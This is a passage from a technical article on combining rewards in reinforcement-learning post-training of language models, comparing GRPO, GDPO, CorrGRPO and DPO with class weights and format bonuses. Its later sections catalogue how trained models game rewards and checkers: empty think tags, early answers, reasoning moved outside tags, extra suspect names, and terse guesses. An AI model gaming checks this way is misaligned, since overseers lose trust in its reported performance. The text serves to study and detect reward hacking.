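Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that adjusting reward weights may not be enough when one reward is much easier to earn. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share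 of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, it improved accuracy on one of five benchmarks, lowered it on three and left one unchanged.

Format is usually the easier reward too, so giving the format bonus only to correct answers might help in the same way. It would also remove the incentive to format correctly from groups in which every answer is wrong. But a model that usually mislabels messages with the rare label would then get little training in formatting its answers to them.

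Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) applied GDPO to content moderation in *ADAGUARD*. Their model reads a message and a list of policies and decides whether the message violates each one. They chose GDPO to keep differences in format from outweighing the reward for correct verdicts. Reinforcement learning raised the per-policy F1 score from 76.5% to 80.1% for one model and from 46.3% to 64.5% for another. Their reward ablations concern how the model decides when to reason, so these gains can't be credited to GDPO. They dealt with class imbalance by adjusting the proportion of violations in the training data, without a class weight.

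Other results are less favourable to GDPO. *OpenVLThinkerV2* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and GDPO on the same 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, using the same data and compute. Across 18 benchmarks, GDPO scored higher on seven, lower on seven and the same on four. It scored 22 points higher on a text-recognition test marked out of 1,000 and 2.9 percentage points lower on a mathematics test, and most other differences were below one point. The benchmarks measure task performance, so they could miss an improvement in format.

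Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, normalised five rewards separately for an agent that answers questions by searching. None of four versions beat a single combined reward with a correctness gate. Verma's algorithm shares only its abbreviation and basic idea with NVIDIA's. Verma attributes the result to correlated rewards. Good searches find better evidence but cost more, so the separate terms partly cancel each other.

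There is little evidence for this diagnosis. One version crashed, another ran out of memory, and the combined reward benefited from a separate method for stabilising training. The explanation also applies only when the rewards conflict. Accuracy and format usually rise together, especially with a strict extractor, because a malformed response then loses both rewards. Separate normalisation would punish that mistake twice, which may be excessive but would not make the terms cancel.

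### Keeping the sum and changing the divisor

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the plain sum of rewards and change only the number that divides it. The variance of a sum depends on the variance of each reward and on how the rewards vary together, so a reward with a large scale dominates the standard deviation. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which has no scale. For two rewards that both vary within the group, the advantage is

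A_i = (r_i − mean) / √(2 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between accuracy and format. If only one reward varies, the divisor is 1.

This preserves the class weight, because the weight appears in the numerator and cannot affect ρ. It also keeps a small bonus small. If all eight responses in a group agree on the label and the bonus is 0.5, a single malformed response gets an advantage of −0.44.

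The next table compares the methods on the group of two right, five wrong and one malformed response, with a bonus of 0.5. It shows how much higher the advantage is for a right answer than for a well-formed wrong one, and for a well-formed wrong answer than for the malformed response. The GDPO figures leave out the batch step.

| Method | Right over wrong: harmful | Right over wrong: harmless | Wrong over malformed: harmful | Wrong over malformed: harmless |
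|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.29 | 1.70 | 0.11 | 1.62 |
| GRPO without dividing | 10 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GDPO, weights inside the rewards | 2.31 | 2.31 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| GDPO, weights after normalising | 23.1 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| CorrGRPO | 6.41 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

GRPO without dividing, GDPO with the weights applied afterwards, and CorrGRPO all keep the 19 to 1 ratio between the labels and apply the same format pressure to both. The correlation has little effect in this example, so CorrGRPO behaves much like GRPO without dividing, and a large class weight could leave format just as neglected.

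CorrGRPO can also produce enormous advantages if the two rewards differ even slightly in scale. With a lenient extractor, a group might contain only malformed right answers and well-formed wrong ones. The correlation is then −1 and the square root is zero, so the formula divides by the small constant that implementations add for stability. Such groups are most likely when a model can answer correctly but hasn't learned the format, so anyone using CorrGRPO with a format bonus should put a lower limit on the divisor.

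Hu, Jing and colleagues trained four sizes of a coding model on a sum of seven rewards, including a small one for format. CorrGRPO gave the best average across four benchmarks at every size. The 7-billion-parameter model passed 51.5% of problems when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. On the three smaller models, GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.2 points, which again suggests that GDPO's advantage is not general.

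The improvement didn't extend to every reward. On the benchmark used for training, the 7-billion-parameter model passed all the tests on 24.1% of problems after CorrGRPO, compared with 15.8% after GRPO. But it did worse on the easier, more structural requirement that programs run without errors, which 80.7% met after CorrGRPO and 85.5% after GRPO. On tool calling, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by about 2.7 points on average for two models, but that test did not include GDPO. None of these experiments used a class weight.

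### The same aims with preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, without sampling groups or computing rewards during training. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]),

where σ is the logistic function, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β here sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. Since there is no group normalisation, nothing cancels a weight on a pair.

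A developer can teach format by using malformed responses as the rejected examples. *MeXtract* (2025), on extracting details such as the year from scientific papers, made them from correct JSON by removing commas, swapping double quotation marks for single ones, or converting parts of the output to another format. The faults were based partly on errors earlier models had made, which matters because a model learns little from being trained to avoid mistakes it never makes.

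*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling family of language models, used pairs of responses with identical reasoning and different formatting. The loss covered only the formatting, so that training would not penalise valid reasoning in the rejected response. GRPO gives every token in a malformed rollout the same negative advantage, so it can't penalise the formatting without also penalising the reasoning.

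Class weights carry over by multiplying the loss for each pair. Suppose a share p of messages that look alike are harmful. For those messages the pairs prefer "harmful" and have weight w_pos, and for the rest they prefer "harmless" and have weight w_neg. If x is β times the expression in square brackets for choosing "harmful" over "harmless", the weighted loss is lowest when

σ(x) = p w_pos / (p w_pos + (1 − p) w_neg).

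This is above one half, and so moves the model towards "harmful", when p exceeds w_neg / (w_pos + w_neg), the same 5% threshold as for the class-weighted reward. However, DPO moves the model relative to its reference, so if the reference strongly favours "harmless", the shift may be too small to change the label.

*PVminerLLM2*, discussed earlier for its weights on rare codes, is the closest example of this approach. Every rejected output in its constructed pairs is valid under the schema but has a wrong, missing or extra code. The loss also ignores the brackets and field names of the JSON, so the model learns about content from the pairs, not format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised F1 on the main codes from 77.0% to 81.4%. Recall rose by six points and precision by more than two. The gain can't be credited to the class weights alone, because the method made several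 other changes.

One of those changes was a safeguard that format training may also need. DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response as long as it lowers that of the rejected one more, which can damage structured output. Ordinary DPO scored 70.2%, well below the supervised model it started from. *PVminerLLM2* therefore adds a term that raises the probability of important tokens in the chosen response when they become too unlikely. In its ablation, this term mattered more than any other component.

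A dataset that targets both accuracy and format would contain two kinds of pair. Format pairs would compare a well-formed right answer with a malformed version of the same answer, and would have the same weight for every label. Accuracy pairs would compare the same well-formed right answer with a well-formed wrong one, and would use the class weight. The developer could leave out pairs that compare a malformed right answer with a well-formed wrong one, and so would not have to rank the two.

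## How models game these rewards

Reward gaming occurs when the reward rises without the intended improvement, because the reward measures the goal imperfectly. The term describes this result and does not imply a motive. Training reinforces responses that score well, even when they do so for the wrong reason.

### Gaming a check and obeying a bad reward

A model can also maximize its reward as designed and still behave in ways its developer doesn't want. With weights of 10 and 0.526, flagging a message that has a 6% chance of being harmful earns more on average than letting it through. If the moderators then face too many false alarms, the developer chose the wrong weights, even though the program compared the labels and assigned the rewards correctly.

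A model can output empty think tags and earn the format bonus without reasoning. The developer offers the bonus to get the model to reason, but the reward program can only detect the tags.

Even a perfect check of the labels would reward the extra flags, so a model that over-flags is optimizing a bad reward. Leaving the reasoning tags empty is gaming, because a perfect check for reasoning would give empty tags no reward. The two also need different fixes, since a better answer extractor won't reduce over-flagging and changing the class weights won't make the model write reasoning between the tags.

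In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the checking program only tested whether the output gave the right label to each listed train. Some models gamed this check by listing the trains with their labels instead of stating a rule. The behaviour appeared in models trained by reinforcement learning with such checks, including GPT-5, but not in models without that training, such as GPT-4.5.

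### Disappearing reasoning in content moderation

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models to decide whether content breaks Meta's policies. When the reward depended only on the final label, the reasoning shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. Responses became a brief or empty explanation followed by "true" or "false".

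Liu and colleagues call this shrinkage of the model's reasoning "reward hacking". By the test above, however, the model optimized an incomplete reward rather than gaming it. The reward had no term for reasoning, and even a perfect check of the labels would have scored a bare label as highly as one with reasoning. The same shrinkage under a format bonus would be gaming, because the bonus is meant to encourage reasoning and a ten-word think block passes most format checks.

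The rate of factual errors also fell during training, but this was because shorter responses contained fewer statements that could be wrong. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning preserved the reasoning but led to more factual errors. The model wrote plausible arguments for its label that had little basis in the policy.

The researchers then used a reward with four equally weighted terms:

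- **Accuracy** rewards the right final label.
- **Format** rewards reasoning and an answer in the required structure.
- **Length** rewards a response within a target range.
- **Rubric** scores the reasoning itself, using a language-model judge or human annotations. One question for the judge is whether the reasoning compares two profile pictures correctly.

The table gives results on one of their three tasks, in per cent.

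| Model and reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy and format | 58 | 43 | 49 |
| With length | 61 | 41 | 49 |
| With length and rubric | 71 | 54 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy and format | 49 | 46 | 47 |
| With length | 67 | 45 | 54 |
| With length and rubric | 69 | 54 | 60 |

Longer responses alone did not improve precision for either model, but the rubric raised it by 13 and 9 points. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. But the estimates are imprecise. For Qwen3-8B, the F1 interval is 41 to 58 with the first reward and 51 to 71 with the full reward.

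Models can also exploit the new terms. Accuracy now makes up only a quarter of the reward, so a wrong label with well-presented reasoning can earn up to 0.75 if the judge misses the mistake, while a correct label with neither reasoning nor structure earns 0.25.

### Early answers in medical questions

Even when a reward requires a think block, a model can earn it without putting its reasoning there. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter base model with PPO on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. A malformed response earned −1, a well-formed wrong answer 0 and a well-formed right answer 1.

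The model learned the format and at first reasoned inside the tags. Later it began the think block with the answer, justified it afterwards, and wrote much less. Then it moved its step-by-step reasoning before the opening think tag and put only the conclusion inside. By the end of training, most of the reasoning was back inside the tags, but some responses still showed the earlier patterns.

Zhang and colleagues penalised early answers, but the model switched to other wordings that gave the answer away. When the reward also penalised wrong answers, performance fell slightly and the model gave more early answers. The trained model still improved at the task while gaming the format. It was about as accurate as a supervised model on similar questions and about 8 points better on a different set.

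Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried a more elaborate penalty for both habits:

R = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early answer − 0.3 × text before the think tag.

To detect an early answer, a program converts the think block into a vector and compares it with vectors for phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold, that score becomes the penalty. The last term is a fixed penalty for too many words before the opening tag. Training used REINFORCE, an older algorithm without group normalisation, so the sizes of the penalties matter.

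The table compares models trained with and without the penalties on 200 questions from each source. "Gaming" is the percentage of responses that triggered either detector.

| Model | Familiar exam: accuracy | Familiar exam: gaming | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, no penalties | 41 | 11 | 20 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, penalties | 42 | 6 | 15 | 36 |
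| Qwen2.5-3B, no penalties | 34 | 23 | 19 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, penalties | 40 | 5 | 19 | 20 |

The penalties helped Qwen on both sets but made Llama worse on the unfamiliar questions. The gaming rates could also be too low, because Tarek and Beheshti measured them with the same detectors that set the penalties. A model that learned to reveal the answer in new words, as in *Med-RLVR*, would appear to have stopped gaming the reward.

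The experiment also provides little evidence about early answers. In a separate test without the penalties, 13% of responses had too much text before the think tag, and at most 1% triggered the early-answer detector. The penalties cut the share with too much text to 2%, but the share that triggered the detector was already too low to fall much.

### Filled-in fields and extra names in AVCORP

Many structured outputs have fields for intermediate judgements, and a reward for filling them in is easy to earn. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to detect deception in Avalon, a game of hidden roles. The model plays an investigator trying to identify the two "Evil" players among four others. After each round, it fills in its hypotheses about each player, its level of suspicion, its beliefs about what they are thinking, and a list of suspects.

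The first version of the reward added five scores between 0 and 1. During training, four of them reached their maximum and gave no further signal. One gave full marks for stating two hypotheses and a choice of Good or Evil for each player, even if the choice was wrong. Another combined a score for valid suspicion levels with a score for strongly suspecting the Evil players, so a model could earn the maximum by strongly suspecting everyone.

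Saad and colleagues replaced these two terms with rewards for assigning each player to the right side and for suspecting Evil players more than Good ones. They also checked the fields more strictly. The table gives averages over three training runs and 25 test games. "Exact" means the model's final list contained both Evil players and nobody else.

| Training | Exact | F1 of final list | Players named per round | Precision, all rounds | Recall, all rounds |
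|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, before original rewards | 36.0% | 0.70 | 1.47 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| GRPO, original rewards | 33.3% | 0.78 | 2.97 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Supervised, before revised rewards | 38.7% | 0.69 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| GRPO, revised rewards | 64.0% | 0.86 | 1.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The improvement on these synthetic games was large, but in 20 games played by people, exact matches on the final verdict stayed at 40.0% after GRPO with the revised rewards.

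In a borderline case of gaming, the model trained with the original rewards named about three suspects, although there are always two. The fifth reward was the F1 score of the list of suspects, which gives partial credit, so an unsure model can score higher by naming more players. If the model is certain of one Evil player and knows nothing about the other three, its expected F1 is 0.667 whether it names one, two, three or four players. If it knows nothing about any of them, naming two at random scores 0.5 on average, three 0.6 and all four 0.667.

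The program calculated F1 correctly, so even a perfect check of F1 would have rewarded the extra names. But if F1 was meant to stand for identifying the pair, a perfect check would have given nothing for a list of three. Whether the check was at fault therefore depends on what the developer wanted the term to measure, which is a good reason to write that down before training. Here it seems more accurate to say that the model optimized a bad reward, because F1 gives partial credit by design. The remedy would be a different reward, and Saad and colleagues suggest scoring the number of names, but they haven't tested it.

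The same incentive exists in other tasks where the model may give several labels. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model learned to list many emotion words because each extra word could match the reference and synonyms carried no penalty. *AffectGPT-RL* addressed this by scaling the reward down when the list was longer than the reference.

### Calculating what degenerate policies earn

A developer can find many of these problems before training by calculating the reward for policies that do no useful work. The table lists these rewards for the 1,000 messages, with a format bonus of 0.5. Responses are well-formed unless otherwise noted.

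| Policy | Average reward, no class weights | Average reward, weights of 10 and 0.526 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels with reasoning | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Perfect labels, empty think tags that the check accepts | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Both labels in the answer tags, extractor accepts any match | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Model A | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Model B | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Always "harmless" | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Always "harmful" | 0.55 | 1.00 |
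| Perfect labels, no tags, lenient extractor | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even with class weights, a model that always gives the same answer earns two-thirds of the maximum reward, whichever of the two answers it gives. This is as much as it would earn for perfect labels without tags. The policies in the second and third rows exploit the checks, so changing the class weights cannot fix them.

Average rewards alone don't determine what training will favour. Standard GRPO largely cancels the class weights, so the column without weights is often the better guide. A useful check is to run a few invented groups of responses through the actual training code and see which get positive advantages.

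The same exercise shows a weakness in the original rewards in *AVCORP*. A model that fills in every field, calls all four players Evil, suspects them all strongly and names them all earns full marks on the first four terms and 0.667 for F1, or 4.67 out of 5. Under the revised rewards it earns 3.67, because it chooses the right side for only half of the players and does not rank them. This makes its shortfall from a perfect response four times as large. Saad and colleagues calculated the F1 of this policy when they evaluated their detectors, and the policy got none of the 25 games exactly right.

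A developer should also test the checking program on deliberately bad outputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) did this for JSON tool calls. A check for the required keys alone accepted 87% of the bad calls. Checking the tool name as well reduced this to 75%, and also checking the argument values reduced it to 37%. The check rejected all the bad calls only after Ray added rules against extra fields, duplicate keys and surrounding text. These percentages depend on the mix of bad calls that Ray invented, so they don't predict how often a model would produce such calls.

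Ray found a similar weakness in math-verify, a tool for checking mathematics, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All ten contained the correct value but not the required final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 right answers, but it could parse fewer outputs. For the moderation task, useful test cases include outputs with two conflicting labels, an answer block inside the think block, or the phrase "not harmful".

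Outputs invented to test a reward may not include the mistakes that a particular model tends to make. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled 16 programs per task from an untrained coding model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. These counts predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

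### When reward rises and correctness falls

Errors in the checking program do not always ruin training. A false positive gives a reward to a wrong response, and a false negative withholds it from a right one. If the rates of these errors are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, a right response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

*Checking the Checkers* explains that subtracting the group's mean leaves a learning signal proportional to J. A program that accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the signal is weaker but still favors right responses. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that, under GRPO with random errors, wrong responses die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative.

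Format checks and answer extractors make errors that are not random. If a check accepts empty think tags once, it accepts them every time, and the model can learn to produce them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such errors cause reward and correctness to diverge. Let p be the share of responses that the program accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the program never rejects a right response, the share of right responses is p(1 − q). It falls when

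p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted responses is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more responses are accepted. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 50% to 70%, the reward rises by a third, but correct responses fall from 30% to 24% of all responses.

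The share of accepted responses that are wrong can grow even though the program gives every accepted response the same reward, right or wrong. Accepted errors affect each update in proportion to how common they are, so their effect grows as they become more common. An update that raises the probability of right responses relative to rejected ones may raise the probability of accepted errors even more, because all these responses depend on the same parameters.

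Moya and colleagues showed this with a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The program that graded responses checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right responses, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the program accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were right.

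In the starting mixture, the program accepted 30 of every 70 wrong responses, which gives a J of 0.57. Random errors at that rate would have slowed learning without reversing it, but here every wrong response the program accepted used the same trick.

Recurring errors may still do little harm if they don't share a single trick. Zhang trained one copy of a coding model on the original tests and another on the larger set, each for 400 steps. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the wrongly accepted programs had real bugs, but the two models ended only 0.20 points apart on new tasks. The share of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The programs were wrong in many different ways, which may be why no single mistake spread. Empty tags are more like the copied hint because they work on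 every prompt.

A second route to falling correctness needs no faulty check, only a reward that is easier to earn than the main one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* analyses a choice between two strategies. One always earns the easy reward and earns the main reward with probability η. The other earns the easy reward with probability η and the main one with probability η + (1 − η)ρ, where ρ measures how often the extra effort succeeds. If each reward is worth 1, the easy strategy earns more by

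(1 − η)(1 − ρ).

In this simplified model, GRPO ends up with the easy strategy wherever it starts, provided η and ρ are below 1.

An experiment with Qwen3-4B combined a reward for correct math answers with a reward for responses under 200 tokens. The model learned to write nine-token guesses and solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63.4% when trained on the correctness reward alone. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, it solved 58.1%, and its responses were still 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone.

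A format bonus is safer than this length reward because a correct answer can nearly always have the correct tags too, so η is close to 1. The risk of gaming is greatest on hard prompts. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) warns that a model tends to exploit a format reward where correct answers are rare and the format is easy. If the rare class is the hard one, format gaming is most likely to begin on harmful messages, which are too few to change the overall averages much.

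### Measurements that expose gaming

The reward curve alone cannot show whether a model is gaming the reward. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of training, with every response, reward and gradient, cannot in general reveal wrong responses that the reward accepted, because the record would be the same if all the accepted responses were right. Detecting these errors requires information from outside the reward.

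| Behaviour | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| One label for almost everything | Recall per class and the share of each label | Recall on one class falls while accuracy holds up |
| Too many rare labels | Precision at the real class frequencies | Precision falls while balanced accuracy rises |
| Better tagging, same judgement | Share of readable outputs per class, with strict and lenient extraction | Only the strict score rises |
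| Empty or shrinking reasoning | Words of reasoning per class | Reasoning shrinks while the reward holds or rises |
| Answer before reasoning | Position of the first stated label | The label appears in the first sentence |
| Text outside the tags | Words before and after the blocks, and responses cut off at the length limit | Either number rises |
| Several answers at once | Labels per response and exact matches | More labels but no more exact matches |
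| Filled-in fields | Average and spread of each reward term | A term nears its maximum while accuracy stays flat |
| Unknown tricks | A random sample of accepted responses, read by people | Responses that earned the reward without doing the task |

Measuring recall for each class would reveal the collapse to the majority label on the readmission task, and measuring precision would reveal the false alarms that *VULPO* reports under heavy weights. Counting the text outside the tags would detect garbled endings like those in Ring-Zero.

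Precision needs particular care if the developer has balanced the test set. With recall R on harmful messages, a false-alarm rate F and a real share π of harmful messages,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

On a test set with equal numbers of each label, Model B's precision would be 90% instead of 32%.

The share of readable outputs helps explain sudden failures. In *RLAR* (2026), three trained models scored exactly 0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models had put their answers in a box instead of using the marker the instructions asked for, so these scores don't measure their arithmetic.

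Comparing strict and lenient extraction measures smaller problems of this kind. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that lenient extraction added 1.2 to 2.0 points for models trained on large combinations of rewards, but 9.2 points for one trained on only three. It also reports a check for padding, because one reward required at least three lines of reasoning. The model averaged about six lines, so it was not just writing the minimum.

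Measurements can't cover tricks that nobody has thought of, so people still have to read some of the responses. If 5% of accepted responses contain a trick, a random sample of 60 will include at least one about 95% of the time. When some labels are rare, reviewers should sample each class separately, because 60 accepted responses drawn from all classes would include only about three responses to harmful messages.

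Such audits can also improve training. Moya and colleagues used the results to adjust each update so that it made the known errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. Correctness on the digit task reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.
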